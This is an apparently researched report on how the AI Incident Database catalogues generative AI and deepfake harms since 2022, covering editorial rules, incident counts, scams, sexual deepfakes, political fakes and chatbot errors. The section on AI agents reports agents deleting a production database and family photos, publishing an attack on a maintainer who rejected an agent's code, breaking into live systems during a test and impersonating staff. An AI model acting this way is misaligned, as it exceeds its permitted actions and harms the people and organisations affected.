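# Generative AI and Deepfake Cases in the AI Incident Database since 2022

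## How news reports become AI incident records, and what changed after 2022

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public catalogue of harms and near harms involving artificial intelligence. Its editors build it mainly from news reports, but they also use court filings, regulators' notices and company disclosures. Since late 2022, a large share of new entries has concerned generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request) and deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered media showing people saying or doing things they did not). Newspapers and annual surveys of AI cite the database's totals as a sign of how much harm AI is doing. How those totals should be interpreted depends on how editors turn articles into entries.

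Sean McGregor, a machine learning safety researcher, started the collection in 2018 as "a humble spreadsheet", as he put it in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), a talk at a workshop of the US standards agency NIST. The name uses "incidents" because "accidents" and "failures" would have excluded intentional harms, "vulnerabilities" and "hazards" did not describe events, and "crashes" was too narrow. That choice became important later because it allowed the database to include a scammer's deepfake even when the software that made it worked as designed.

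The database opened to the public in November 2020. Its early backer, the non-profit Partnership on AI, presented it in *When AI Systems Fail* as a tool for people who build or buy AI. For example, a product manager planning a recommender system for children could look up Incident 1, in which YouTube Kids recommended inappropriate content. The Responsible AI Collaborative, an organisation that exists for this purpose, now runs the database, with McGregor as executive director.

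### From an article to an incident ID

On 14 August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC published a story about a patient who had agreed to let an AI scribe, a program that writes up medical consultations, transcribe a first appointment with a urologist. The scribe added a false claim that the patient was taking illegal drugs. By 18 September the AI Incident Database's home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, listed the story as the evidence for Incident 1695.

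Anyone can submit such an article through a web form that asks for its address, published title, author, date and full text. The database calls each submitted article a "report", and a human editor decides what it is evidence of. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists five questions for the editor to answer: whether there is a specific event, whether an AI system can be identified, whether that system helped to cause the harm, whether there is harm or credible near harm beyond ordinary inconvenience, and whether at least one source supports the essentials. To answer the third, the editor applies a but-for test, considering whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. The scribe story passes easily because one appointment produced one false entry in one person's medical record, and no entry of that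 kind would have existed without the software.

An event counts as a "near harm" only if something outside the system stopped the damage. Editors can log one when a bank clerk interrupts a customer who is about to send money to a caller using a cloned voice, but they usually do not when a robot detects its own fault and shuts down.

The editor first searches for an existing record of the same event. If there is none, the editor creates an incident ID, a numbered entry for one event or a group of related events, and writes a title and a neutral description of about 500 characters. The editor also tags who built the system, who used it, who was harmed and what technology was involved.

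People who quote the AI Incident Database sometimes confuse reports with incident IDs. One ID may have a single report or many. Incident 884, about a Russian organisation that allegedly used AI against candidates in the 2024 US election, has 14 reports. A second newspaper's story, a lawsuit a year later or a regulator's inquiry adds a report without changing the number of incidents.

The reviewing staff is small: the AI Incident Database's *About* page lists two incident editors, Daniel Atherton and McGregor. Its leaderboard credits Atherton with submitting 902 new incidents, compared with 156 from all anonymous submitters and 93 from Khoa Lam, a former editor. So although anyone can submit an incident, most entries begin with an editor searching for incidents.

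### Event dates and hedged titles

Each incident ID carries the date of the event, which can be long before the date an editor created the ID. Atherton and McGregor give an order of preference for choosing the event date: the day the harmful event occurred, then the day harm first occurred in an ongoing episode, then the earliest identifiable event in a series. Filing and publication dates are fallbacks.

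Editors can add an incident years after it happened. In mid-September 2026 they added Incident 1691, in which a man reportedly used ChatGPT to plan a knife attack on three small boys in Zürich. The attack took place on 1 October 2024, and the new report came out of the trial. Incident 1690, added the same week, is based on a local television story from October 2022 about a Kansas police lieutenant who used a licence-plate reader system to follow his estranged wife. Under the rule on dates, this 2026 entry counts toward the total for 2022.

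As a matter of policy, titles in the database often include "reportedly", "allegedly" or "purportedly", because the editors record public allegations of harm without ruling on whether each one is true. Atherton and McGregor prescribe these adverbs for claims that rest on a source's allegation or a pending lawsuit. Where a company has admitted the event, or a court or regulator has formally found a violation, the editor may state it without a qualifier. If a case settles without an admission, the editor keeps "alleged". Deepfakes get extra care because it may be unclear whether AI was used. The suggested wording is "Video Reportedly Identified as AI-Generated", and a detection tool's output may not be enough to support a stronger claim. If later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, editors may have to remove the record from the incident collection.

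### One model, endless incidents

These rules work much better for a self-driving car that hits something than for a chatbot with millions of users. The editors anticipated this problem less than a month after ChatGPT's release.

*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) responds to a backlog of articles in the database's queue that described a danger but no event. It introduces a category for them, the "issue", defined as an alleged harm from an AI system that has not yet happened or been observed. The paper's hardest example is a set of at least nine reports about facial recognition systems that Israeli security forces used on Palestinians at checkpoints. None of the reports documented a misidentification, so under the old rules the editors had to leave them in the queue or argue that the system's mere existence was a harm. The new category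 allowed the editors to add them to the database immediately as issues.

In a blog post of the same name on 9 December 2022, McGregor and colleagues gave simpler cases. One was an article warning that deepfakes bring new risks to online relationships. It did not count as an incident because it gave no specific example.

The second new category, the "variant", covered repeated incidents. If the checkpoint system did misidentify people and every case became public, editors would have to decide whether each was a separate incident. Every entry takes an editor's time, so indexing them all by hand would soon become unworkable. McGregor and colleagues saw the same problem in text generators such as GPT-3 and image generators such as Stable Diffusion, because a single generator could produce thousands of similar harms that nobody reports. They defined a variant as an incident that shares the causes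 of a known incident, produces similar harms and involves the same system. Variants would be listed under the first incident of their kind, each with a number after a decimal point, so editors would not have to investigate every one fully.

The number of indexed incidents had more than doubled during 2022. In the same post, the three editors wrote that they expected the curve "to soon become vertical" as generative models reached the public.

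*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes why editors still found it hard to decide what counts as one incident. When a language model has millions of monthly users, even a small chance of a false answer can affect thousands of people. Disinformation campaigns run for months, cross borders and change as they go, and journalists often cover many separate fakes in one story. The editors recorded some cases individually and grouped others. A deepfake aimed at Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady, had enough reporting to get its own ID, while a broad Russian effort to weaken Western support for Ukraine became a single entry.

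The 2026 guide turns that habit into a rule. A bounded campaign by the same people with the same tools and aim can be one incident. An episode within it can have a separate ID if it has its own date, victim or consequence and would be useful to find on its own, but editors should not create an ID for every post or image. One event counts as a variant of another only if both involve the same system and have similar causes and harms. If the system is unknown in either event, Atherton and McGregor consider it safer to keep two incidents and link them as related.

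That last provision strongly affects how deepfakes are counted. If a news story does not name the tool behind a fake, the case cannot meet the variant test and will tend to get its own ID. A thousand similar voice-cloning frauds might therefore yield dozens of incidents or none, depending on how many of them journalists covered separately.

### The first wave, November 2022 to June 2023

The change appears early in the roundups, the blog posts in which the editors list new incident IDs and describe patterns among them. The archive of the AI Incident Database's *Blog* has one for each month from November 2022 to April 2023 and a joint one for May and June. The January *AI Incident Roundup* (Schwartz and Lam, 2023) gave ChatGPT and other large language models their own icon. In February, Schwartz and Lam again noted many cases involving these models.

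Lam (2023), in *ChatGPT Incidents and Issues*, sorted the January influx by type of harm. Students had used the chatbot to cheat on assignments and exams. Kenyan workers who labelled disturbing text for its content filters had reported psychological harm and poor pay. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and Immunefi, a platform that pays for reports of software bugs, had both banned ChatGPT submissions after poor ones overwhelmed their reviewers. Lam also included invented citations and users who had tricked the model into giving bomb-making instructions, but noted that nobody knew whether anyone had followed them. Some of these cases would probably count as issues rather than incidents under the 2026 guide, which now requires a false or offensive answer to have a documented consequence.

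By March the new incidents also included fake voices and faces. Schwartz and Lam wrote of a continuing "deluge" of deepfake incidents and listed 17 new IDs, 488 to 504. Twelve of the 17 involved generative AI, with seven listed under "Deepfake", three under chatbots and language models, and two under other generative AI. In Incident 492 a fraudster used an AI copy of a son's voice to take thousands of dollars from his Canadian parents. In Incident 495 high school students posted a deepfake of their principal making violent, racist threats, which frightened the community and damaged the principal's reputation. In Incident 490 the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld closed its submissions because of a surge in machine-written stories. At the end of March, McGregor (2023), in *Why ChatBots Go Rogue and AI Risk Checklists*, told the database's mailing list that language models accounted for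 "a huge proportion" of the incidents then coming in.

### Counting the incidents

The most widely used annual figures come from the AI Index, a yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. A chapter in its latest edition, Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), reports 362 incidents in 2025 and 233 in 2024, after annual totals that had stayed under 100 until 2022. A newspaper count, The National's *When AI goes wrong* (2025), gave different numbers on 2 July 2025. It reported 163 incidents so far that year and called this the second-highest annual figure, which implies that 2022 and 2023 each had no more than 163 in its count.

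| Period | Incidents | Source and date of count |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | under 100 | Stanford HAI, 2026 |
| 2022 | fewer than 163 | The National, July 2025 |
| 2023 | fewer than 163 | The National, July 2025 |
| 2024 | 233 | Stanford HAI, 2026 |
| 2024 | 265 | The National, July 2025 |
| 2025, to 2 July | 163 | The National, July 2025 |
| 2025, full year | 362 | Stanford HAI, 2026 |
| 2026, February to 21 September | 336 new IDs, whatever the event date | Difference between ID numbers 1361 and 1697 |

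The two totals for 2024 differ by 32, and the obvious reason is late additions. Both Stanford HAI and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warn that editors keep updating the figures for past years, so a published total may not match the live database. Oddly, the lower number appears in the later publication, most likely because the 2026 survey carried its 2024 figure over from an earlier snapshot. If so, the familiar 55 per cent rise from 233 to 362 compares an early count for 2024 with a later count for 2025. Measured from 265, the rise is 37 per cent. The 362 will also grow as editors find more events from 2025.

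Counts from other catalogues are not interchangeable with those from the AI Incident Database. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which automatically gathers cases from news in many languages, logged 435 incidents in January 2026.

Running totals avoid the problem of shifting years because ID numbers follow the order of entry. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) counted 148 new IDs for May to July 2026, compared with an earlier count of 108 for the three months to the end of January.

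| Date | Running total | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | just under 100 incidents | McGregor and colleagues |
| December 2022 | just over 400 incidents | McGregor and colleagues |
| End of March 2023 | ID 504 | Schwartz and Lam |
| 2024 | more than 750 incidents, more than 3,000 reports | Paeth and colleagues |
| End of January 2026 | ID 1361 | Atherton |
| May 2026 | 6,173 reports | McGregor |
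| End of July 2026 | ID 1618 | Atherton |
| 21 September 2026 | ID 1697 | AI Incident Database |

The highest ID slightly overstates the number of incidents, because editors retire a number when they merge duplicates, but the sequence still gives a fair idea of how fast the database grew. The steep rise forecast in 2022 came later than predicted. From the end of March 2023 to August 2024, editors added about 15 IDs a month, slightly fewer than the 17 added in March 2023, even though generative AI was spreading quickly throughout that time. The steep rise came between August 2025 and July 2026, when they added 466 IDs, or about 39 a month.

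## What the database has recorded: fraud, sexual images, political fakes and chatbot errors

Scams were the largest group of new entries in the AI Incident Database from February to July 2026. In two roundups, Atherton sorted the 109 incident IDs from February to April into eleven themes and the 148 from May to July into ten. The table merges some of the smaller themes so that the two periods can be compared.

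| Group | February–April 2026 | Share | May–July 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 22 | 20% | 27 | 18% |
| Political fakes and influence campaigns | 16 | 15% | 25 | 17% |
| Sexual images | 11 | 10% | 12 | 8% |
| Errors in legal and other formal records | 10 | 9% | 19 | 13% |
| Chatbot harms to people | 9 | 8% | 11 | 7% |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 12 | 11% | 11 | 7% |
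| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 | 11% | 12 | 8% |
| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 7 | 6% | 18 | 12% |
| Public-sector decisions, gambling, work and pricing | 10 | 9% | 13 | 9% |
| All new IDs | 109 | | 148 | |

These groupings are editorial. Atherton put each incident ID under a single theme, even when two or three applied, and warned readers not to treat the numbers as measures of how often each harm occurred. The first five groups account for 62 per cent of the earlier batch and 64 per cent of the later one.

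Earlier roundups are harder to compare. For August and September 2024, Atherton reported 46 new incident IDs and a "significant rise" in non-consensual deepfakes. The roundup for June and July 2025 covered over 60 new IDs. For August to October 2025, Atherton listed 38 of the 101 new IDs under deepfakes, but that list mixed investment scams with sexual extortion and political clips, and eight of the 38 were also listed under elections.

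Atherton posted a roundup for August to October 2026 on 6 November. By mid-November the home page of the AI Incident Database showed Incident 1828, so editors had added 210 IDs since the end of July. They added 131 of these after 21 September, or about 70 a month, compared with 49 a month from May to July.

### Fraud

In the typical investment scam, a fake video shows a politician, news presenter or business leader recommending a trading platform. Atherton's list of IDs added in the three months to January 2026 includes versions using Thai newsreaders, Greece's finance minister and government figures in Guernsey, Malta and Cyprus. Another five used Elon Musk, one of them to sell a supposed diabetes treatment. The script changes little from country to country, but scammers usually pick someone the local audience trusts.

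They then spread the video on social media, often through paid advertisements that the platform targets at people likely to respond. According to the AI Incident Database, scammers in the Guernsey case (Incident 1288) backed up the video with fabricated images and fake local news articles. Ryan's *Deepfake celebrity ads drive new wave of investment scams* describes the same mix of adverts and invented news, along with cloned trading platforms. One network reportedly used cloaking software across 15,500 web domains (Incident 1486). Cloaking can show a harmless page to a platform's reviewers and the scam page to everyone else.

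Scammers contact people who respond to the advertisement and get them to make a small first payment. BrokersView (2026), a trade news site, describes the case of a woman in Markham, Ontario, whom it calls Denise. She saw a Facebook video of Musk and sent $250 to the platform it promoted. Two days later the scammers told her she had earned US$30. They sent false documents showing her investments growing, so she took out a second mortgage and put in hundreds of thousands of dollars more. When she tried to withdraw her money, they demanded "taxes and fees". She borrowed $500,000 from family and friends and used her credit cards to pay, and lost $1.7 million in total.

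Only the start of that story depends on AI. The small early profit, the forged statements and the withdrawal fee are much older tricks that a fraudster can carry out without generative AI. The fake video probably matters mainly because it brings in many more people at very little cost.

The largest investment fraud here with a victim count took place in Sweden. Fraudsters used fabricated videos and profiles of the journalist Gabriel Mellqvist and the investor Günter Mårder to spread false stock tips on Meta's platforms. This was a pump-and-dump scheme, which involves promoting a share one already owns and selling it once other people's purchases have raised the price. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1256* puts the damage at around 500 million kronor ($52.5 million) and at least 5,000 investors, or about 100,000 kronor each. The fraud went on throughout 2025, but the editors gave it one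 ID and dated it 24 October, the day of the earliest Swedish report they found.

By contrast, another incident involved a single missing dog, Archer, a beagle mix from Deltona, Florida. After his owner, Bill Cosens, posted about him online, a caller claimed that a vehicle had hit Archer and asked for $2,800 for emergency surgery. The scammers sent AI-generated pictures of the dog on an operating table. Cosens became suspicious after checking the supposed clinic's address and paid nothing. Archer later came home safely. The AI Incident Database dates the episode (Incident 1478) to 12 April 2026, but AARP, the US organisation for older people, places it in March. A similar attempt involving a missing puppy called Hazel is recorded separately as Incident 1477. The two missing pets therefore count as two incidents in the database's totals, while the 5,000 Swedish investors count as one.

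Voice-cloning scams usually target one family at a time. The caller imitates a relative's voice and demands money before the victim has time to check. Between May and July 2026 the editors added a $13,000 extortion scam in which the caller imitated a Washington man's daughter (Incident 1482), a fake kidnapping call to a mother in the San Francisco Bay Area (1505), a fraud that cost a resident of Indore, India, about $2,000 (1566) and a ransom scam in Missouri (1615). There is often little evidence that AI produced the voice, because victims seldom record the call.

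Organised groups also use voice software on a much larger scale. In September 2026 prosecutors in Taipei indicted 57 people over a romance scam that allegedly took at least NT$900 million ($28 million) from more than 20,000 victims (Incident 1824). According to the news agency report on the AI Incident Database's home page, the ring had separate teams for finding targets, handling new "customers" and returning to old ones. Attackers targeting the Norwegian bank DNB appeared in a Microsoft Teams meeting as live deepfakes of its chief executive and chief financial officer and asked for a transfer of several million (Incident 1246). Staff recognised the fraud and stopped it.

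Other scams use fake doctors to sell health products. In November 2026 the Medical Chamber of Slovenia warned about a video of the surgeon Erik Brecelj promoting Detoxil Water, a supposed cure for parasites (Incident 1819). The makers had replaced his words in a real recording, adding a claim that the product "kills 98% of parasites in 72 hours". The AI Incident Database also lists a Swedish campaign that impersonated the doctors Agnes Wold and Anders Tegnell (Incident 1242). In London, the hospital trust Guy's and St Thomas' warned of fake clinicians endorsing weight-loss patches (Incident 1405). Besides losing money, victims may harm their health if they delay real treatment.

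The same group may be behind some of these advertisements. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Ads Fuel Massive International Dietary Supplement Scam* (2026), an entry in the organisation's automated monitor, describes a criminal network in Sofia that promoted supplements with deepfakes of well-known people. It had operated since 2019 and took more than €240 million. The AI Incident Database has separate IDs for medical adverts in Bulgaria, Croatia, Albania and Kosovo. If investigators traced several of them to one group, the editors would have to decide whether to treat them as a single campaign. They have already started grouping cases that involve "Quantum AI", a fake investment brand that dates from around 2020. Atherton is making Incident 1236 the central record for the brand, though individual lures still have their own IDs.

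### Sexual images

In October 2023, girls at Westfield High School in New Jersey discovered that boys had been sharing fake nude pictures of them in group chats. Students said that one or more classmates had made the images over the summer from ordinary photos. The AI Incident Database lists Clothoff, a "nudify" app that turns photos of clothed people into fake nudes, as one of the systems allegedly involved (Incident 597). The school suspended one accused student, who soon returned to class. Francesca Mani, a 14-year-old victim, and her mother Dorota began campaigning for stronger laws, took their campaign to Washington, and won support from both parties. Fortune (2023) reported on their campaign and a similar case near Seattle.

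The Westfield case came towards the end of 2023. *Deepfakes and Child Safety* (Atherton, 2024) surveys that year's incidents and the responses to them, and opens by noting that AI-generated abuse material involving children had increased during the year. The survey has some historical importance because the editors published no roundups for July to December 2023.

Two years after the Westfield case, a student at a secondary school in Zacatecas, Mexico, allegedly made similar sexual images and distributed or sold them online. Students said the student took photos around the school to use as inputs. Victims and parents described a catalogue of images of more than 400 minors, sorted by grade and class group. According to the AI Incident Database, state prosecutors opened an investigation and offered the victims psychological and legal support (Incident 1266).

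The Zacatecas incident has one report. The AI Incident Database's *Report 3294* shows 57 reports attached to Westfield, where the school never disclosed how many girls were affected. Westfield was an early case in a suburb of New York, and a victim and a parent were willing to speak publicly, so the number of reports reflects press interest more than the number of victims.

School cases have continued. Atherton listed seven in the roundup for November 2025 to January 2026, including a teenager in Johor, Malaysia, whom police arrested for allegedly making and selling images of schoolmates (Incident 1352). Administrators at Lake Zurich High School in Illinois learned of explicit images in February 2026, and editors of the AI Incident Database (2026) added the case in July (Incident 1574). Clothoff was still in use that spring. The OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Nudes of 18 Minors Spark Investigation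 in Almería* (2026) describes a Spanish investigation into images of at least 18 girls from one school.

According to the US radio station WCBM, a broader count by the magazine WIRED found that almost 90 schools in 28 countries had reported such cases since 2023, affecting at least 600 students. The real number of victims is probably much higher, since the allegations from Zacatecas alone involve more than 400.

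In each of these school cases, someone had to create the images and then find a way to share them. Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, did both at a user's request. From late December 2025, it reportedly generated sexualised images of adults and children and posted them publicly as replies on X (Incident 1329). Atherton described such systems as "on-demand" production spaces for sexualised content. This single entry covers all the victims, and its title gives no count of them. The editors gave later episodes their own IDs, including one in which users asked Grok to remove the redactions from photos of women and children in the Epstein files (1511).

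Adults are often the victims in this group too. In Silleda, a town in Galicia, two men allegedly made and distributed sexual images of 22 women (Incident 1614). Two US cases involve prosecutions under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the 2025 federal law against publishing such images without consent (Incidents 1500 and 1501).

### Political fakes

In May 2023 a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter (Incident 543). US share prices dipped briefly before local officials said that nothing had happened. People could check whether there had been an explosion, and the image's influence ended within hours.

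In Bulgaria in February 2026, a network of allegedly fake Facebook profiles promoted posts by a party called There Is Such a People before an election (Incident 1466). AI reportedly supplied only the profile pictures, which helped the accounts pass as real people. Atherton considers this case especially useful because it does not depend on one spectacular fake. Fact-checkers had no false image to refute, since the deception was about how many people supported the party. The network's effect is also much harder to judge, because the number of promoted posts doesn't show whether any voter changed their mind.

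Most political entries fall between these two. Before Ireland's presidential election in 2025, a fake news broadcast announced that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn (Incident 1258). In Kosovo, one set of AI-generated airport videos showed voters arriving from abroad to support Albin Kurti (1515), and another showed them opposing him (1516). Fourteen of the 25 political IDs from May to July 2026 concern Kosovo, and Atherton had searched specifically for older cases from there.

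Governments and parties also produce such material. The editors do not normally record political satire, but they make exceptions when an official body blurs the line between real and altered evidence. In January 2026 the White House shared a photo of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a protester in Minnesota, allegedly altered with AI to make her appear to be crying (Incident 1357).

Widespread fakery also makes genuine footage easier to dismiss. In March 2026, amid rumours during the war in Iran, a real video showed that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was alive, but Grok reportedly told users it was a deepfake (Incident 1495). Two days later, Gemini and Grok reportedly misidentified an authentic photo of graves dug after a strike on an Iranian school as a picture of an unrelated disaster (Incident 1493). Atherton classified both incidents as political influence, although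 they could equally count as chatbot errors.

### Chatbot errors

When chatbots give the public false information, the effects are sometimes easy to trace and sometimes almost impossible to trace. In December 2025 a Canadian musician lost a concert booking after Google's AI-generated search summary falsely linked the musician to sexual offences (Incident 1316). That same month, Charlie, the Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot, was reported to have given incorrect tax filing guidance "at scale" (Incident 1310). Far more people may have received Charlie's answers, but it is hard to know who filed a wrong return because of them.

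Invented citations are easier to document, because lawyers and governments put them in public records that opponents and journalists can check. The prominent US law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reportedly filed an emergency bankruptcy motion with AI-generated errors in April 2026 (Incident 1558). Britain's Crown Prosecution Service reportedly cited false authorities in two extradition appeals (1603). In India, a company law tribunal reportedly relied on precedents that did not exist (1573), which is more serious because the error got into a ruling. South Africa's draft national AI policy (1467) and a revised white paper from its home affairs department (1548) reportedly included fictitious references.

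The number of IDs for formal records rose from 10 to 19 between the two roundups, the largest proportional increase among the first five groups. Eleven of the 19 concern court cases, and nine of those have event dates in 2024 or 2025, so much of the increase comes from older cases that the editors added in mid-2026.

The most serious allegations concern people who died after long conversations with a chatbot. ChatGPT allegedly encouraged a 23-year-old Texan towards suicide in July 2025 (Incident 1259). The AI Incident Database's *Large language model developers*, a page that lists incidents by type of company, includes an allegation by the parents of a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon that ChatGPT reinforced his suicidal thinking and failed to intervene (Incident 1783). Families often have transcripts, so what the chatbot wrote may not be in dispute. It is much harder to establish whether the person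 would have lived without the chatbot, so the editors' but-for test gives no firm answer in these cases. Atherton acknowledges that causality is not always clear in these records.

OpenAI has estimated that about 0.05 per cent of messages to ChatGPT, or one in 2,000, contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. It also reported that model updates had led to 65 to 80 per cent fewer answers that broke its guidelines across several areas of mental health. Atherton added the analysis to the database as Incident 1253 and argued that treating harmful replies as rare errors could hide a danger in systems designed to simulate care and keep users engaged.

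By mid-2026 the chatbot group also included violence against others. Of the eleven IDs from May to July, six concern attacks, killings or threats, and three concern suicide or attempted suicide. ChatGPT allegedly helped plan a mass shooting at Florida State University (Incident 1487) and a stabbing at a school in Pirkkala, Finland (1489). In a related case, ChatGPT had flagged a user's violent chats before a school shooting in British Columbia in February 2026, but OpenAI allegedly did not alert the police (1375).

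### AI agents

In 2026 the editors began recording more incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files or using accounts. Atherton noted an increase in the February to April batch. A coding agent deleted the production database of a company called PocketOS while working in what should have been a separate test environment (Incident 1469). Another agent allegedly deleted 15 years of family photos while tidying a desktop (1441). In February an agent named MJ Rathbun allegedly published a blog post attacking a volunteer who maintains Matplotlib, a charting library, after the volunteer rejected its code (1373). Ars Technica, a technology news site, had to retract its article about the dispute because it presented AI-generated text as quotations from the volunteer (1392).

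The roundups list 12 agent and cybersecurity cases for February to April and 11 for May to July, so they do not show a continuing rise. But Atherton left several important agent cases from late July for the next roundup, and the later cases tend to be more serious. In July, OpenAI models reportedly broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test (Incident 1604). In late October, agents operated by Trajectory Labs, a safety-testing firm, tried to exploit the website of the research organisation Epoch AI and impersonated staff (Incident 1828).

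Some of this evidence now comes from AI developers. In September 2026, CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* covered six of the company's disclosures. A month later, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported further cases involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical", but it took months to discover or disclose them.

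## What commentators concluded from the rise

In February 2026 Daniel Atherton, the AI Incident Database's most active editor, wrote in its roundup for November 2025 to January 2026 that "deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". Within days, newspapers were calling deepfake fraud industrial. That spring, researchers including the database's executive director, Sean McGregor, argued that incident totals cannot show whether AI is becoming more dangerous.

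### Fraud as an industry

Atherton focused mostly on how easily scammers can repeat the same fake endorsement. Atherton called this "industrialized plausibility" and attributed it to realistic fakes that cost little to make, wide distribution and weak verification. A fake video only has to convince a viewer for long enough to act. Scammers can make many versions and adjust them based on which attract clicks and messages. This would explain why a single roundup included nearly identical scams in Thailand, Greece, Guernsey and Canada.

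Judging by their titles, about 28 of the 108 incident IDs in that roundup are for scams that used AI impersonation or other synthetic media. That is enough to show that fraudsters use the method repeatedly, but not that it is their "default", because a database of AI incidents leaves out every fraud committed without AI.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 4,400 of roughly 73,000 investment fraud complaints to the FBI in 2025, or 6 per cent, mentioned AI. Mengesha and colleagues think the true share is higher, partly because about 85 per cent of the complaints involved a type of cryptocurrency scam that the FBI associates with synthetic media. The range from 6 to 85 per cent is too wide to confirm or refute Atherton's claim.

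On 6 February, four days after Atherton's post, the Guardian published "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". The Irish Examiner ran the same story as "AI experts say deepfakes now at 'industrial' scale". In it, Simon Mylius, an MIT researcher, calculated that "frauds, scams and targeted manipulation" had been the largest category of reported incidents in 11 of the previous 12 months, and said there was now "effectively no barrier to entry". Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher who studies AI-powered scams, said the tools had become so cheap that almost anyone could use them, and that they were improving faster than most experts thought. He considered voice cloning already excellent but thought video could still improve, and he expected the worst damage to be a complete loss of trust in digital institutions.

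The point about cost best supports the view that this harm is becoming routine, because it doesn't depend on the number of news stories. If a convincing fake becomes cheaper to make, a scam can pay off with fewer victims. The article's longest example is much weaker evidence. Jason Rebholz, who runs the AI security company Evoke, interviewed a job applicant whose video image turned out to be AI-generated, and concluded that if his start-up was a target, everyone was. That is a lot to infer from one failed attempt, and the fake was poor enough that Rebholz noticed its blurred edges and unconvincing background.

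Booth (2026) examined longer trends in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, published in TIME in January. Reports of malicious actors using AI had risen eightfold since 2022, more than any other type. Before 2023, self-driving vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems that incident reports cited most often. Since then, incidents linked to deepfake video had outnumbered those involving all three combined. But reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025.

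These falls strengthen the case that the rise reflects a real change. If growing press interest in AI had lifted every category equally, reports of discrimination should have risen too. Malicious use also grew much faster than total incidents, which roughly tripled between 2022 and 2025, based on Booth's growth rate of 50 per cent a year to 2024 and the later full-year counts. However, journalists may have become more interested in deepfakes and less interested in biased algorithms. Atherton told Booth that the rise in incidents partly reflects greater media scrutiny of AI. The way incidents were labelled may also affect the comparison, since Booth counted deliberate disinformation as malicious use, separately from misinformation.

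### How the MIT tracker sorts incidents

Booth's breakdown and the fraud category that Mylius cited both come from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which uses a language model to label incidents from the AI Incident Database and collects none of its own. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports that 1,600 incidents have been classified so far.

In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) described a process in which a model reads the reports attached to an incident, summarises them, lists the harms and assigns a type of risk and a cause. In a separate request, the model rates the severity of each harm using only the structured list of harms, because Mylius found that commentary in the original articles contributed to errors. The model also records a short reason for each decision so that people can trace mistakes. In early spot-checks, about 20 per cent of incidents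 had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's.

The types of risk fall into seven broad domains, divided into 24 subdomains. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation is one of the 24, so it can be the largest category in a given month without coming close to a majority. An earlier snapshot of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* attributed 35 per cent of all incidents, and 57 per cent of those from 2025, to malicious actors. Of the 426 incidents involving malicious actors, 329, or about 27 per cent of the whole database, were in the fraud subdomain. Atherton sorted incidents by hand and got a similar result, with scams the largest group in both roundups from February to July 2026.

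According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the share of incidents involving fraud rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share that someone caused intentionally. Systems that generate video, voice or images now account for around half of reported incidents. The share blamed on a lack of capability or robustness has fallen, but this doesn't mean AI systems fail less often, because a category's share shrinks whenever other categories grow faster.

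The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) tested the labels. Two expert reviewers classified ten incidents separately, then discussed their differences and agreed on an answer for each. The researchers compared the answers of eight language models with the reviewers' agreed answers.

The reviewers' first attempts show how much judgement the task requires. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement), their agreement was 0.31 on the severity of harm and 0.56 on the level of risk under the EU's AI Act. Several models matched or beat the reviewers' level of agreement on severity, risk domain and cause, but four of the eight models did worse than chance on the EU risk level. After the researchers clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human level on all five classifications.

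The pilot covered only ten incidents, so one changed answer moves some scores by 10 percentage points. Its design also favoured the models. The researchers tested the improved instructions on the same incidents they had used to write them. They also compared the models with the agreed answers but compared the reviewers with each other before any discussion, which probably made the human level easier to beat. Only two incidents came from the malicious-actors domain, so the study provides little evidence about how well the tracker identifies fraud. Still, occasional mislabelling could hardly produce an eightfold rise unless the model made very different mistakes for different years.

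Relabelling incidents can alter smaller trends. In the earlier snapshot, 35 per cent of incidents were in the EU's high-risk class, compared with 26 per cent in the current overview from the MIT AI Risk Initiative. The database grew by about a third in between, so the number of high-risk incidents would have stayed at a little over 400. New instructions or a new model probably changed the labels on older incidents, since it's unlikely that almost none of the new ones were high-risk.

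### Counting deepfakes

Counts of deepfake incidents differ much more than counts of all incidents. The National found 190 in the database's history up to 2 July 2025. Cybernews, a commercial publisher of online security news, counted 179 in 2025 alone, according to the technology site TechRound. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 296. Surfshark, which sells virtual private networks, reached 580 for the first half of 2025 by combining the database with figures from Resemble.AI, a voice technology company.

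| Who counted | Period | Deepfake incidents | Share of all incidents in the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| The National | 2014 to 2 July 2025 | 190 | 17% |
| Abraham and colleagues | March 2017 to September 2025 | 296 | about 25% |
| Cybernews | 2025 | 179 | 52% |
| Surfshark | January to June 2025 | 580 | not comparable |

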